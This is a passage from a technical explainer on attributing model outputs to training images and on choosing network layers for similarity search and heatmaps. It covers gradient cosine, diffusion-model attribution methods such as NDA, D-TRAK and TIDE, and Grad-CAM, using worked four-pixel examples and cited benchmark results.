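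Patch matching suits flipped pictures because it can match a horse's head on the left of one picture with a head on the right of another. It works only if the features of each patch are insensitive to the flip and the first search does not discard the mirrored picture before the patch comparison.

### What gradient cosine measures

The gradient of the loss on an example measures how quickly that loss rises as each of the model's parameters increases. Two examples have a high gradient cosine when the same small change to the model would reduce the loss on both. A test picture has no known label, so the method uses the label the model predicts.

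Hanawa and colleagues explain the success of this measure with a linear classifier. Let p be the model's list of class probabilities for an example x with label y, and let e_y be a list with a 1 for that label and zeros elsewhere. The residual r = p − e_y is the model's error. The gradient for the weights of class c is r_c x, the error for that class times the input. For a second example x′ with residual r′, the sums factor neatly:

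gradient cosine = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′).

cos(r, r′) can be negative only when the two labels differ. With only two classes, the two entries of a residual are equal and opposite, so cos(r, r′) is 1 for matching labels and −1 for different ones. Since pixel values are never negative, no picture with the other label can rank above one with the predicted label in this case.

The near-perfect scores on the class test therefore come partly from using the labels. For one CIFAR-10 model, a logistic regression with only 35% accuracy, pixel cosine found a training picture with the predicted class 26% of the time, while gradient cosine did so essentially every time. The test checks agreement with the predicted class, so even a poor model can get a perfect score. On the subclass test, the residuals alone scored about the same as chance, so the information about subclasses had to come from the rest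 of the gradient.

Dividing by the lengths of the gradients also matters. Without it, a training picture with a very long gradient can rank first even if that gradient's direction is not much like that of the test picture's gradient. For the small CIFAR-10 network, the plain dot product of gradients scored 0.71 on the class test, compared with 0.99 for the cosine. Influence functions scored 0.10 because a few extreme pictures kept ranking first. Their cosine version reached only 0.12 on the same network, so scaling does not fix every gradient method.

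### Why gradients do not escape the flip

The same formula exposes a problem with flips. The linear model with weights w = [1, −1, −1, 1] gives t = [9, 5, 1, 1] and its mirror twin A = [1, 1, 5, 9] a score of 4. With a cut-off of 2, a logistic version gives both a probability of 0.88, and both have a residual of −0.12. Their gradients are

−0.12 × [9, 5, 1, 1] and −0.12 × [1, 1, 5, 9].

The cosine between the gradients for the image and its flipped copy is 0.259, exactly the cosine between their pixels. The flip does not change the model's output, but it moves the pixels, and the gradient is the residual times the pixels.

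A still ranks above B = [7, 5, 3, 1], whose different label gives it a gradient cosine of −0.966. A third training picture, C = [9, 1, 1, 1], which has the same label as t, shows the problem. The model gives C a score of 8, so by the model's output, C is less similar to t than A is. But C has a gradient cosine of 0.924 with t and only 0.252 with the flipped picture. The method therefore explains t with C and the flipped picture with A.

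This does not contradict the proof by Crabbé and van der Schaar that loss-based explanations are invariant whenever the model is, because the proof also requires f(Px) = f(x) to hold at neighbouring parameter settings. That condition fails here, since raising the first weight from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.9 to the score of t but only 0.1 to the score of A.

Now build the symmetry into the model by giving the two outer pixels one shared weight, u, and the two inner pixels another, v:

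score = u(x₁ + x₄) + v(x₂ + x₃).

With u = 1 and v = −1, this model gives every picture the same score as before. But its gradient is the residual times the vector (x₁ + x₄, x₂ + x₃), and that vector is (10, 6) for both t and A. Their gradient cosine is now 1, while C's cosine with both is 0.942, so A ranks first for either orientation. So two models that compute the same function can have different gradient explanations, depending on whether the symmetry is part of the design or only a property of the trained weights.

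Learned symmetry can cause an even larger loss in a network with hidden layers. In the four-pixel network, t activates only the fall filter and A activates only the rise filter. Every parameter that affects the output for t has a zero gradient for A, and vice versa, so their gradient cosine is 0 even though the network gives them the same output. Forcing the two filters to share mirrored weights would make the gradients match, if the network breaks ties in its maximum the same way for both pictures.

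Restricting the gradient to the last layer avoids much of the problem if the last hidden layer is invariant. The linear formula then uses the hidden layer's representation instead of the pixels, so equal outputs and equal representations give equal gradients. This fits the results of Crabbé and van der Schaar, who used only the last layer's parameters for two loss-based methods and found invariance scores of 0.99. However, the comparison may lose detail within the class.

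Another fix is to average the gradients for x and Px, using the same label, before taking the cosine. Like an averaged explanation, the averaged gradient is the same for both orientations. For the linear model, it equals the residual times the symmetric part of the picture, and it gives the same cosines as the model with shared weights (1 for A and 0.942 for C). It also matches training in which every picture appears in both orientations, because each picture then contributes two gradients. But averaging can remove left-right detail that a deeper network uses.

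To check whether a network needs this repair, one can compare the gradient cosine between x and Px with the average for unrelated pictures that have the same label. Pictures from other classes would be too easy a baseline, because the residuals already make their gradients less similar.

### First, middle or last in language models

Researchers who estimate the influence of training texts on language models also disagree about which layer to use. Calculating gradients over all parameters of a large model takes a lot of computation, so many use only the last layer. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argue for using the first layer instead.

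Their argument is based on what they call the cancellation effect. Some weights receive large gradients from individual examples but barely move during training, because the examples push them in opposite directions. These weights can inflate many influence scores while contributing little to what the model learns. The cancellation ratio for a set of weights W is the sum of the sizes of all the gradients, multiplied by the learning rate, divided by the distance the weights moved.

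Yeh and colleagues tested the idea on a small convolutional network that sorts news articles into topics. They used TracIn, which compares the loss gradients of two examples at several points during training. For each choice of layer, they removed the training texts with the strongest scores, retrained the model and measured the change in the probability of the correct class. Removing supporting texts should lower this probability, and removing opposing texts should raise it.

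| Layer used | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing supporting texts | Change after removing opposing texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

The first layer did much better than the last, and about as well as all layers together. Gradients at the last layer were also less specific. The average cosine between gradients for two different texts was 0.23 there, compared with 0.035 at the first layer. Leaving out the model's bias parameters, the constants added at each layer, increased the effect of removing supporting texts from 0.036 to 0.065, although they made up only 102 of the 21,222 parameters, not counting the word embeddings.

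The gradient at an early layer passes back through all the later layers, so it also reflects how the model used each word, even if the early layer itself seems too simple to capture the meaning of a text. An early layer's gradient therefore carries different information from its representation, and the success of one is no evidence that the other will work.

In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) dispute the result. They tested four larger language models, from RoBERTa-Large to Mistral 7B, on eight standard language tasks. After adding artificial noise to the training data, they trained each model, removed the 30% of examples that the influence scores marked as least helpful, and trained it again. They repeated each configuration with ten random seeds. They conclude that middle attention layers are the better choice and that the cancellation ratio is an unreliable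 guide.

The two experiments test different things. Yeh and colleagues looked for the texts that matter to a single prediction, while Vitel and Chhabra looked for training examples that harm performance on a whole task. Yeh and colleagues considered detecting mislabelled examples as a test but preferred deletion because it measures influence more directly. They also note that their claim about the last layer may not hold when only that layer is fine-tuned or when the model generates text. An early layer may be better for explaining one prediction and a middle layer for cleaning a dataset.

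Neither result carries over easily to pictures. Training on a text changes only the embeddings of the words it contains, so first-layer gradients are specific to texts that share words. The first filters of an image network apply to every part of every picture, and they are close to the pixels, where a flip reduces similarity the most.

Vitel and Chhabra also suggest ranking the training examples separately at each layer and then adding up the ranks, which prevents a layer with large values from dominating. This could help when combining the layers of an image model, but it would not make the result invariant. In the four-pixel network, B ranks above A at the filters and the pooled layer, and A ranks above B only at the final sum, so B ranks higher overall.

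### A procedure for choosing

The first step is to shortlist layers whose outputs change little when an image is flipped. The planted-twin test identifies them by checking whether a picture's mirror image comes first among its neighbours. The candidates should include each layer's average over positions, the outputs of complete blocks and, if computing time allows, gradients averaged over both orientations. A detailed middle layer that fails the test can still be useful if the search compares each training example's activations with both h(x) and h(Px) and keeps the better match. In the four-pixel network, this makes the pooled layer select A. This method is appropriate only if the model treats the two orientations alike.

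The next step is to remove the planted twins and check how often the nearest training picture in each shortlisted layer shares the predicted class and any finer labels. With 500 test pictures, a success rate near 0.64 has a margin of error of about 0.04, so a difference of one or two percentage points between layers means little. If there are no finer labels, merging classes at random and retraining, as Hanawa and colleagues did, can show what the design tends to preserve, but the retrained network is a different model from the one that needs explaining.

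Agreement with the model can be measured by letting the nearest 10 or 20 pictures vote and comparing the result with the model's prediction instead of the true label. If the model and the vote are each right on 900 of 1,000 pictures, they could agree on all of them or disagree on as many as 200, so equal accuracy does not show agreement. It is worth counting agreement separately on the pictures the model gets wrong, because neighbours that support the correct label do not explain the mistake. Agreement is weaker evidence for gradient cosine, which uses the predicted label and will therefore agree with the model almost automatically. Repeating the search with random weights shows whether the ranking depends on what the model has learned.

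Among layers that do similarly well on class and agreement, the one with the best subclass retrieval is usually the most useful for explaining individual pictures. Before choosing it, someone should look at the neighbours of a few dozen test pictures in both orientations, including some the model misclassifies. If the same training examples recur across test pictures, that suggests a class-level explanation. Neighbours that share only a background with the test picture may point to a flaw in the layer or the model.

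Marking the matching parts makes such flaws easier to see. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, search the 50 nearest training pictures for the region that best matches an important region of the test picture, considering only regions that also matter to the model's classification of the training picture. In one example, a network labels a zebra "fence", and the matches link the mistake to a blue background and grassy fields. In a user study, highlighted regions helped people judge whether ambiguous ImageNet classifications were correct, but the same training pictures without highlighting did not.

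## Tracing generated images to training images

Photographers and artists who want credit or payment for a generated picture need to know which training images influenced it. The advice against comparing raw pixels is less clear-cut for models that generate images. In one comparison on three datasets, deep-network features did worse on generated images than whole-image pixel similarity, and a method that compares small patches of pixels came fairly close to a strong gradient method.

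### How a diffusion model generates an image

Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. During training, the software takes an image x, picks a timestep t (usually between 1 and 1,000) and mixes in random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε.

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the first timestep to nearly 0 at the last, so x_t ranges from an almost clean image to almost pure noise. The network receives x_t and t and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared distance between the predicted and the true noise, averaged over timesteps and noise samples. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network's prediction to remove some of it.

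Training with random flips should make this network equivariant, meaning that flipping the noisy image flips the predicted noise. The average loss is then the same for an image x and its mirror image Px. A generated horse and its mirror image should therefore trace to the same training photographs.

### Scoring a method by retraining

The linear datamodelling score (LDS) tests whether an attribution method can predict the effect of leaving out training images. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, applied it to diffusion models as follows:

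1. Draw random subsets of the training set, all the same size, and train new models on each.
2. Record the loss of each subset's models on the image x.
3. For each subset, add up the scores that the attribution method gives its training images for x.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the recorded and predicted results, and average it over many images x.

For example, suppose a method gives four training images scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Four subsets of two images might have total scores of 8, 6, 3 and 1, so the method predicts that the first subset will produce the model that fits x best. If the losses are 0.020, 0.023, 0.022 and 0.027, only the middle two subsets are in the wrong order, and the correlation is 0.8.

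Adding the same constant to every score does not change the LDS, because all subsets have the same size. The high baseline that makes pixel cosines hard to interpret in a flip test is therefore not a problem here.

### Pixels, CLIP, patches and gradients

In *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) used three datasets: CIFAR-10; CIFAR-2, a subset of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 pictures of cars and horses; and 5,000 celebrity faces from CelebA. They calculated the LDS using 64 random halves of each training set and three models per half. They trained the CIFAR models with random flips. For each dataset, they tested the methods on 1,000 held-out photographs and 1,000 generated images.

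The table gives the LDS in percent, so 2.71 means a rank correlation of 0.0271. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions.

| Method | CIFAR-2 held-out | CIFAR-2 generated | CIFAR-10 held-out | CIFAR-10 generated | CelebA held-out | CelebA generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image pixel cosine | 7.87 | 5.44 | 2.71 | 2.61 | 6.16 | 4.38 |
| CLIP cosine | 8.54 | 4.01 | 3.39 | 1.69 | 10.92 | 3.03 |
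| Pixel patches (NDA) | 24.88 | 15.91 | 11.81 | 7.41 | 16.89 | 13.92 |
| Gradient cosine | 5.08 | 2.78 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 3.65 | 3.86 |
| TRAK (gradients) | 11.42 | 5.78 | 2.93 | 2.20 | 11.28 | 7.02 |
| D-TRAK (gradients) | 26.79 | 18.82 | 14.69 | 11.05 | 22.83 | 16.84 |

On generated images, CLIP does slightly worse than raw pixels on all three datasets. The published error margins overlap on CelebA and are barely separate on the other two. But on held-out photographs, CLIP does better than pixels, most clearly on CelebA.

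The patch method, nonparametric diffusion attribution (NDA), scores far higher than either. It reaches 67% to 93% of D-TRAK's score without using the diffusion model. But all the correlations are low, and the best on generated CIFAR-10 images is 0.11.

Gradient cosine does worse than pixel cosine in every column here, although it was very good at finding the right class for classifiers. Much of that earlier success came from the labels, which these diffusion models do not have.

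Zhao and colleagues also removed the 1,000 training images that each method ranked highest for a generated image, retrained the model and generated the image again from the same random seed. The median pixel distance between the old and new images on CIFAR-2 was 8.43 for NDA, 7.68 for D-TRAK and 6.68 for CLIP. On CelebA, the distances were 14.38, 13.18 and 10.30. A larger change suggests that the method found more influential images, but a pixel measure may favour a method that selects by pixels. When they measured the change by CLIP similarity, removing D-TRAK's images had a slightly larger effect than removing NDA's.

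### What D-TRAK compares

TRAK computes the gradient of the loss for each training image and compresses it to a few thousand numbers by random projection. It then gives less weight to directions that are common across the training set and compares the compressed gradients. D-TRAK keeps most of this procedure but takes the gradient of ‖ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², the squared length of the predicted noise, instead of the gradient of the loss. This quantity doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right, and Zheng and colleagues call the choice theoretically unjustified.

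*Diffusion Attribution Score* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial explanation. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the true noise, so it can stay the same when the prediction changes. If the true noise at a pixel is 0, models that predict 1 and −1 have the same loss even though their outputs differ by 2. The squared length leaves out the true noise, but it is also the same for both models. Lin and colleagues therefore estimate the difference between the two models' outputs directly, and report a higher LDS than D-TRAK's.

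How close patch-based methods come to gradient-based ones also depends on how much computation the gradient method uses. On CIFAR-2, Zheng and colleagues reported that D-TRAK with 10 timesteps scored 24.78 on held-out images and 16.20 on generated images. With 1,000 timesteps, it scored 32.37 and 23.94. NDA scored 24.88 and 15.91, about the same as D-TRAK with 10 timesteps but well below D-TRAK with 1,000.

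### Why patches suit a diffusion model

Pixel distance has a stronger theoretical basis for diffusion models than for classifiers. For a finite training set, there is a formula for the network that minimizes the training loss exactly. Given a noisy image x_t, this ideal network estimates the clean image as a weighted average of the training images. The weight of a training image z is proportional to

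exp(−‖x_t − √ᾱ_t z‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ_t)).

The formula converts a pixel distance into a weight that falls quickly as the distance grows. A network that followed it exactly could only reproduce its training images, but real diffusion models also generate new ones.

Zhao and colleagues build on a theory by Kamb and Ganguli that adds two restrictions typical of convolutional networks. The network must predict each pixel from a small neighbourhood and treat all positions alike. The ideal network then compares patches instead of whole images, and a patch from one corner of a training image can influence any part of the output. A generated horse might get its legs from one photograph and its background from another, without resembling either as a whole.

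NDA turns these patch weights into a score for each training image. It adds noise to the generated image at five timesteps, from 100 to 500, and compares the patch around each pixel with every patch in the training set. For each training image, it adds up the 100 largest weights, then sums over all pixels and averages over the timesteps. It repeats the comparison at half the resolution and combines the two results.

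The best patch size depends on the amount of noise. On CIFAR-2, patches 5 to 9 pixels wide worked best up to timestep 300, and patches 21 pixels wide worked best at timesteps 400 and 500. Small patches are enough to restore fine detail, but the network needs more context under heavier noise. Zhao and colleagues chose these sizes by their LDS on held-out images, which gives NDA some advantage on those images. They did not retune the sizes for generated images.

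### Two orientations, two terms

Random flips in effect add the mirror image Pz of every training image z to the training set. The ideal network's weight for a training image then has two terms:

exp(−‖x_t − √ᾱ_t z‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ_t)) + exp(−‖x_t − √ᾱ_t Pz‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ_t)).

The distance from Px_t to z equals the distance from x_t to Pz, so flipping x_t only swaps the two terms and leaves the total weight exactly the same, even though the weight depends only on pixels. A fair pixel method for a model trained with flips should therefore compare both orientations and add the two terms.

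The symmetric and antisymmetric parts of the images show how this sum relates to keeping the better of the two matches. Let s and a be the parts of x_t, and s_z and a_z those of z. With c = √ᾱ_t and v = 1 − ᾱ_t, the sum equals

2 exp(−(‖x_t‖² + c²‖z‖² − 2c s·s_z) / 2v) × cosh(c a·a_z / v),

where cosh(u) = (eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ)/2. Since cosh has the same value for u and −u, the direction of the left-right imbalance makes no difference. When there is little noise, v is small and the better match usually accounts for almost the whole sum. When there is a lot, the cosh term is close to 1 and the symmetric parts largely decide the ranking.

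The four-pixel images show both cases. For simplicity, let c = 1 and x_t = t = [9, 5, 1, 1]. The training images are A, the mirror image of t, and B = [7, 5, 3, 1].

| Noise variance v | Flips in training | Share of weight for A | Share of weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| 4 | Yes | 73% | 27% |
| 100 | Yes | 49% | 51% |

With little noise, the second term moves most of the weight from B to A, as keeping the better match would. With a lot of noise, B is again slightly ahead, much as it is with the average of the cosines for both orientations.

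The same reasoning applies to patches. Flipping a training image mirrors each of its patches, and since the theory ignores where patches are in the image, the ideal network for flipped data would also compare the mirrored patches. The published NDA formula uses only patches from the unflipped training images. Leaving out the mirrored patches probably matters less than leaving out flipped whole images, because a flip moves a pixel by at most 4 positions within a patch 5 pixels wide, compared with 31 in a CIFAR image, although it still changes the direction of a slanted edge.

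Zhao and colleagues did not isolate the effect of flips. The advantage of patches over whole images could come partly from tolerating flips, but also from tolerating shifts or combining parts of several images. Recalculating the pixel and patch scores with both orientations would help separate these causes and could use the models already trained for the LDS.

### Similarity from a different network

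CLIP's layers belong to a different model from the one that generated the image, so its similarity scores would be the same for a well-trained diffusion model and one with random weights. Pixel similarity has the same weakness, so this cannot be the only reason CLIP does worse than pixels on generated images. A more important reason may be that CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, which means it can discard much of the exact colour, edge and texture detail that a diffusion model needs to predict the noise at every pixel. Neither reason explains why CLIP does better than pixels on held-out photographs.

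NDA doesn't use the diffusion model's weights either, so it would fail the model randomization test that Hanawa and colleagues applied to classifiers. It can still have a high LDS because the LDS measures how training data affect newly trained models, and a method can do well by predicting what such models usually learn. Zhao and colleagues call NDA's results a "principled guess" about how the training data influenced an image. They argue that much of this influence is common to different models, but all the diffusion models in their main experiments were U-Nets, a type of convolutional network. NDA could not detect something unusual that one particular model had learned.

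### Text-to-image models

*Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIP was better than pixels for tracing generated images to training images. The researchers used a model that generates pictures from captions, trained on about 100,000 captioned photographs from MSCOCO. For each of 110 generated images, they removed the training images that a method ranked highest, retrained the model from scratch and measured how much its loss on the generated image rose.

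Their most accurate method, AbU+, adjusts the model to unlearn the generated image while keeping its other knowledge, then checks which training images the model now reconstructs less well. The table gives the rise in loss, multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | Time per generated image | 500 images removed | 4,000 images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 3.51 | 3.47 |
| Raw pixels | 0.6 seconds | 3.59 | 3.98 |
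| CLIP | 0.01 seconds | 4.18 | 6.44 |
| DINO | 0.01 seconds | 4.76 | 8.06 |
| DINO with caption features | 0.02 seconds | 4.88 | 8.02 |
| DINO with caption features, tuned | 0.02 seconds | 5.28 | 9.35 |
| D-TRAK | 47 seconds | 5.44 | 9.59 |
| AbU+ | 2.3 hours | 5.83 | 10.70 |

Whole-image pixel similarity is barely better than a random choice. DINO does much better, although it doesn't use the model being explained either. Its self-supervised training includes flipped copies of images, which may help, but the experiment did not test this.

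Several differences could explain why pixel similarity did so much worse here than in the LDS results. MSCOCO photographs show varied scenes that rarely line up pixel by pixel, while the CIFAR and CelebA pictures are small and mostly show a single object or face. The MSCOCO model also uses captions and works on a compressed version of each image instead of its pixels. The LDS uses the scores of all training images, while the removal test depends only on the highest-ranked ones. Wang and colleagues did not test a patch method, so their results are evidence against whole-image pixel similarity but not against local comparison.

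Tuning can make a different network's features more relevant to the model being explained. Wang and colleagues used AbU+ to rank 10,000 candidate training images for each of about 5,000 generated images. They then trained a small network to adjust the DINO and caption features so that their cosine similarities reproduced these rankings. This raised the effect of removing 4,000 images from 8.02 to 9.35, close to D-TRAK's 9.59, without slowing the search.

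Retraining Stable Diffusion, a much larger text-to-image model, would have taken too much compute, so Wang and colleagues measured only how well each set of features reproduced the AbU+ rankings. Good results required caption features, and tuned image features alone did much worse. Flipping an image leaves its caption unchanged, so flips do not affect caption similarity, but caption similarity cannot distinguish two different photographs with the same caption.

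### The generator's own layers

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) introduces TIDE, a method that takes features from the diffusion model itself. TIDE adds up the activations after every transformer block, so it does not require choosing a single depth. A small network converts the sum into a vector, which is compared with others by cosine similarity. The network is trained on rankings produced by TID, a slower gradient method that Liu and colleagues also developed.

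The methods were tested by removing the 2% of training images ranked highest for each generated image, retraining the model and generating the image again from the same noise. The score measures how reliably this changed the generated image more than removing the same number of random training images did. A score of 0.5 means the changes were no more likely to be larger than those from random removal, and 1 means they were always larger.

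| Method | Source of the comparison | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (paintings) | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Different network | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DINO | Different network | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | Model's gradients | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| MUCS | Unlearning | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | Model's gradients | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | Model's activations | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

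TIDE did much better than CLIP and DINO on CIFAR-10 and the paintings. On MS-COCO, its lead over DINO was within the margin of error. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from using the model's own activations, because TIDE was also trained on TID's rankings, and CLIP and DINO were not. Tuning DINO on the same rankings would make the comparison fairer. The experiment also had no pixel or patch baseline.

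Liu and colleagues found that TID worked best when it added the same noise to the generated image and the training images. Using different noise for each lowered its CIFAR-10 score from 0.835 to 0.758. A flip test of such a method should therefore flip the noise along with the image, because mismatched noise could make the method seem more sensitive to flips than it is.

### Tracing to a class or style

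CLIP is more competitive at finding the most influential group of training images. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, retrained a CIFAR-10 diffusion model ten times, leaving out a different class each time, to find the most influential class for each of 2,048 generated images. Average CLIP similarity identified this class 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.9% for D-TRAK and 72.7% for their own method, which unlearns one class at a time. CLIP took less than a minute for all the images, while D-TRAK took more than 30 hours.

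Among 16 artistic styles in a version of Stable Diffusion, CLIP correctly identified the most influential one 33.8% of the time and GUDA 45.6%. AbU, the predecessor of AbU+, scores individual training images and was correct 4.7% of the time, slightly below the 6.25% expected by chance.

Methods that work well for individual images may do poorly on groups because the effects of removing images do not add up. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that summing individual scores often underestimates a group's influence. If a training set contains two nearly identical images of a horse, removing either one may change little, while removing both changes a lot. The LDS also relies on sums of individual scores, so such interactions limit how high any method can score on it.

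## Choosing the layer for heatmaps and concepts

A heatmap shows which parts of a photograph a classifier relied on, so it needs an equivariant layer, which retains position information. Averaging a layer over its positions helps in searching for similar training pictures, but it removes the information needed to draw the map. A concept list should not change when the image is flipped, so it needs an invariant layer.

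### Input gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest heatmap, the input gradient, uses layer zero, the input itself. The software takes the score for "horse", before it is converted to a probability, and works backwards through the layers to compute its derivative with respect to each pixel value. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one for each colour channel, which the software must combine into one number. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) compare the mean, the maximum, the largest absolute value and the root mean square. The last two discard the sign, so evidence for the label and evidence against it look the same.

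An input gradient has the full resolution of the picture, but it measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributes to it. For the linear model with weights [1, −1, −1, 1], the gradient is [1, −1, −1, 1] for every picture. Input × Gradient multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, which gives [9, −5, −1, 1] for t. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a straight path from a reference picture to the actual one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two pictures.

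Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, takes its map from a convolutional layer instead:

1. Run the picture through the network and save the layer's channels. Let A^k_ij be the value of channel k at row i and column j.
2. Compute the derivative of the class score y with respect to each of these values.
3. Average the derivatives over the layer's Z positions, which gives one weight per channel: α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij.
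4. Add up the channels with these weights and set negative results to zero: L_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k_ij). Then enlarge the map to the size of the picture.

The four-pixel network shows why a Grad-CAM map can flip correctly with the image. For t, the fall channel is [4, 4, 0] and the rise channel is all zeros. The network takes the maximum of each channel, so the derivatives in the fall channel add up to 1. Averaging them over three positions gives a weight of 1/3 and a map of [4/3, 4/3, 0]. For the mirror image A, only the rise channel is active, and the map is [0, 4/3, 4/3], the reverse of the first. Grad-CAM adds the channels together, so the channel swap that led to errors in a nearest-neighbour search causes none here.

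The same argument applies to larger networks. Suppose a flip swaps channel k with channel k′ and mirrors the positions in both. If the rest of the network gives the same output for the swapped activations as for the originals, and does so for nearby activations too, the two channels also swap their weights α, and the heatmap flips with the picture. An equivariant layer is therefore enough, provided the layers after it meet this condition.

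### Resolution at each depth

Most convolutional networks shrink their maps as they go deeper. A ResNet50 does so as follows for a picture 224 pixels wide and high:

| Output | Map size | Channels | Pixels between neighbouring cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 224 × 224 | 3 | 1 |
| First group of blocks | 56 × 56 | 256 | 4 |
| Second group | 28 × 28 | 512 | 8 |
| Third group | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 16 |
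| Last group | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 32 |
| Average over positions | 1 × 1 | 2,048 | – |

A 7 × 7 map can separate a horse from its rider if the picture is large enough, but not an ear from an eye. Enlarging the map makes it look smooth without adding detail. Each cell can also depend on pixels well outside its 32 × 32 square, so the highlighted area is only a rough guide to what the cell responded to.

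Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail, since the fully connected layers that follow it in older networks lose spatial information. In their examples from AlexNet and VGG-16, the heatmaps located a cat less accurately at shallower layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, the heatmaps remained good throughout the last group of blocks but were much worse in earlier groups, which have larger feature maps. Moving back a block or two within the last group may therefore make the heatmaps only slightly worse.

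The compromise loses fine detail. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has a 14 × 14 map, and when Selvaraju and colleagues used such maps to outline objects, the outlines missed the thin frames of bicycles. On the ImageNet localization task, which requires the right label and a box around the object, Grad-CAM had an error of 56.51%, compared with 61.12% for input gradients with additional clean-up. VGG-16 got the label wrong in 30.38% of cases, so among correctly labelled pictures the box was wrong about 38% of the time for Grad-CAM and 44% for gradients.

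A ResNet50 averages its last channels over their positions and applies one linear layer, so the "horse" score is an average of 49 cell scores plus a constant. Before step 4 removes the negative values, the last-layer Grad-CAM map is proportional to those cell scores. The map therefore describes the network's last step exactly, but it doesn't show how the earlier layers computed the cells.

The sampling grid that made ResNet50 less invariant at a width of 224 pixels also shifts its heatmaps. The seven columns of the last map are centred every 32 pixels, from pixel column 1 to 193. After a flip, they are centred on the original columns 224, 192, 160 and so on down to 32. Even with perfectly mirrored filters, matching cells in the two maps are therefore centred 31 pixels apart, almost a whole cell. A width of 225 gives eight symmetrically placed columns, so testing at that width, where the software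 allows it, avoids mistaking the grid's effect for a fault in the heatmap method.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM maps usually look cleaner than input gradients, but the two methods are normally applied at opposite ends of the network. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) separated the effect of the method from that of the layer by running each method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of a VGG11 and a ResNet18.

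The first test joins four ImageNet pictures from different classes into a 2 × 2 grid, using only pictures that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence on their own. The localization score is the share of a heatmap's positive values that fall on the picture of the class being explained, so a map spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25. At the input, gradient methods put positive values outside the right picture almost as often as inside it. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient did about as well as Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM did very badly at early layers. Nearly all of the apparent difference between these methods therefore came from the layer. But RISE, which covers the picture with random masks, did poorly at every depth.

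A good localization score doesn't prove that a map is faithful, because a network may use a dog's fur in one corner as evidence for a different breed in another. Rao and colleagues therefore built a second test in which each picture in the grid has its own classifier and cannot affect the others' scores. They put pictures of the same class in two opposite corners and explained a score that only one of them could affect. Gradient methods almost never marked the other picture, but Grad-CAM at the last layer marked both.

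The cause is step 3 of Grad-CAM, which averages the derivatives over all positions and so loses the information about where the score was sensitive. A channel that responds to fur gets one weight for the whole grid, so the heatmap highlights fur wherever it appears. Layer-CAM, a variant without this averaging, did not have the problem. Neither failure shows up in a flip test, because a map that wrongly marks two dogs will still mark both after a flip.

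Noise explains much of the poor performance at the input. When Rao and colleagues blurred VGG11's Integrated Gradients maps at the input, the maps scored higher than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. A symmetrical blur also preserves equivariance. But the best-performing blur had a standard deviation of about 64 pixels on a grid 448 pixels wide, where cells in VGG11's last convolutional layer are only 16 pixels apart. The blurred map therefore has less spatial detail than Grad-CAM's, although it covers the entire network and Grad-CAM's does not. Blurring did not improve Input × Gradient on the ResNet18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalization, which rescales activations and makes the signs of individual contributions less meaningful.

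In a follow-up, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) compared heatmaps at every depth of seven convolutional networks. Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient improved steadily with depth, while Grad-CAM was poor until close to the last layer. They describe a possible trade-off between how much of the network a heatmap explains and how well it locates the object.

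Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the main exception. It starts from the class score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, using rules that can favour positive contributions. One configuration scored highly from the input to the last layer, but the results depended heavily on the rules. Rao and colleagues also point out that two networks computing the same function can get different LRP maps. The localization score counts only positive values, which suits a rule that passes on only positive contributions.

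### Stability under other changes

Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, tested whether heatmaps are as robust as predictions to changes in a picture. They used 500 ImageNet pictures and three networks: ResNet50, VGG16 and the small version of EfficientNetV2. They altered brightness, hue and saturation, which should not change the heatmap, and rotated, shifted and rescaled the pictures, which should change the heatmap in the same way.

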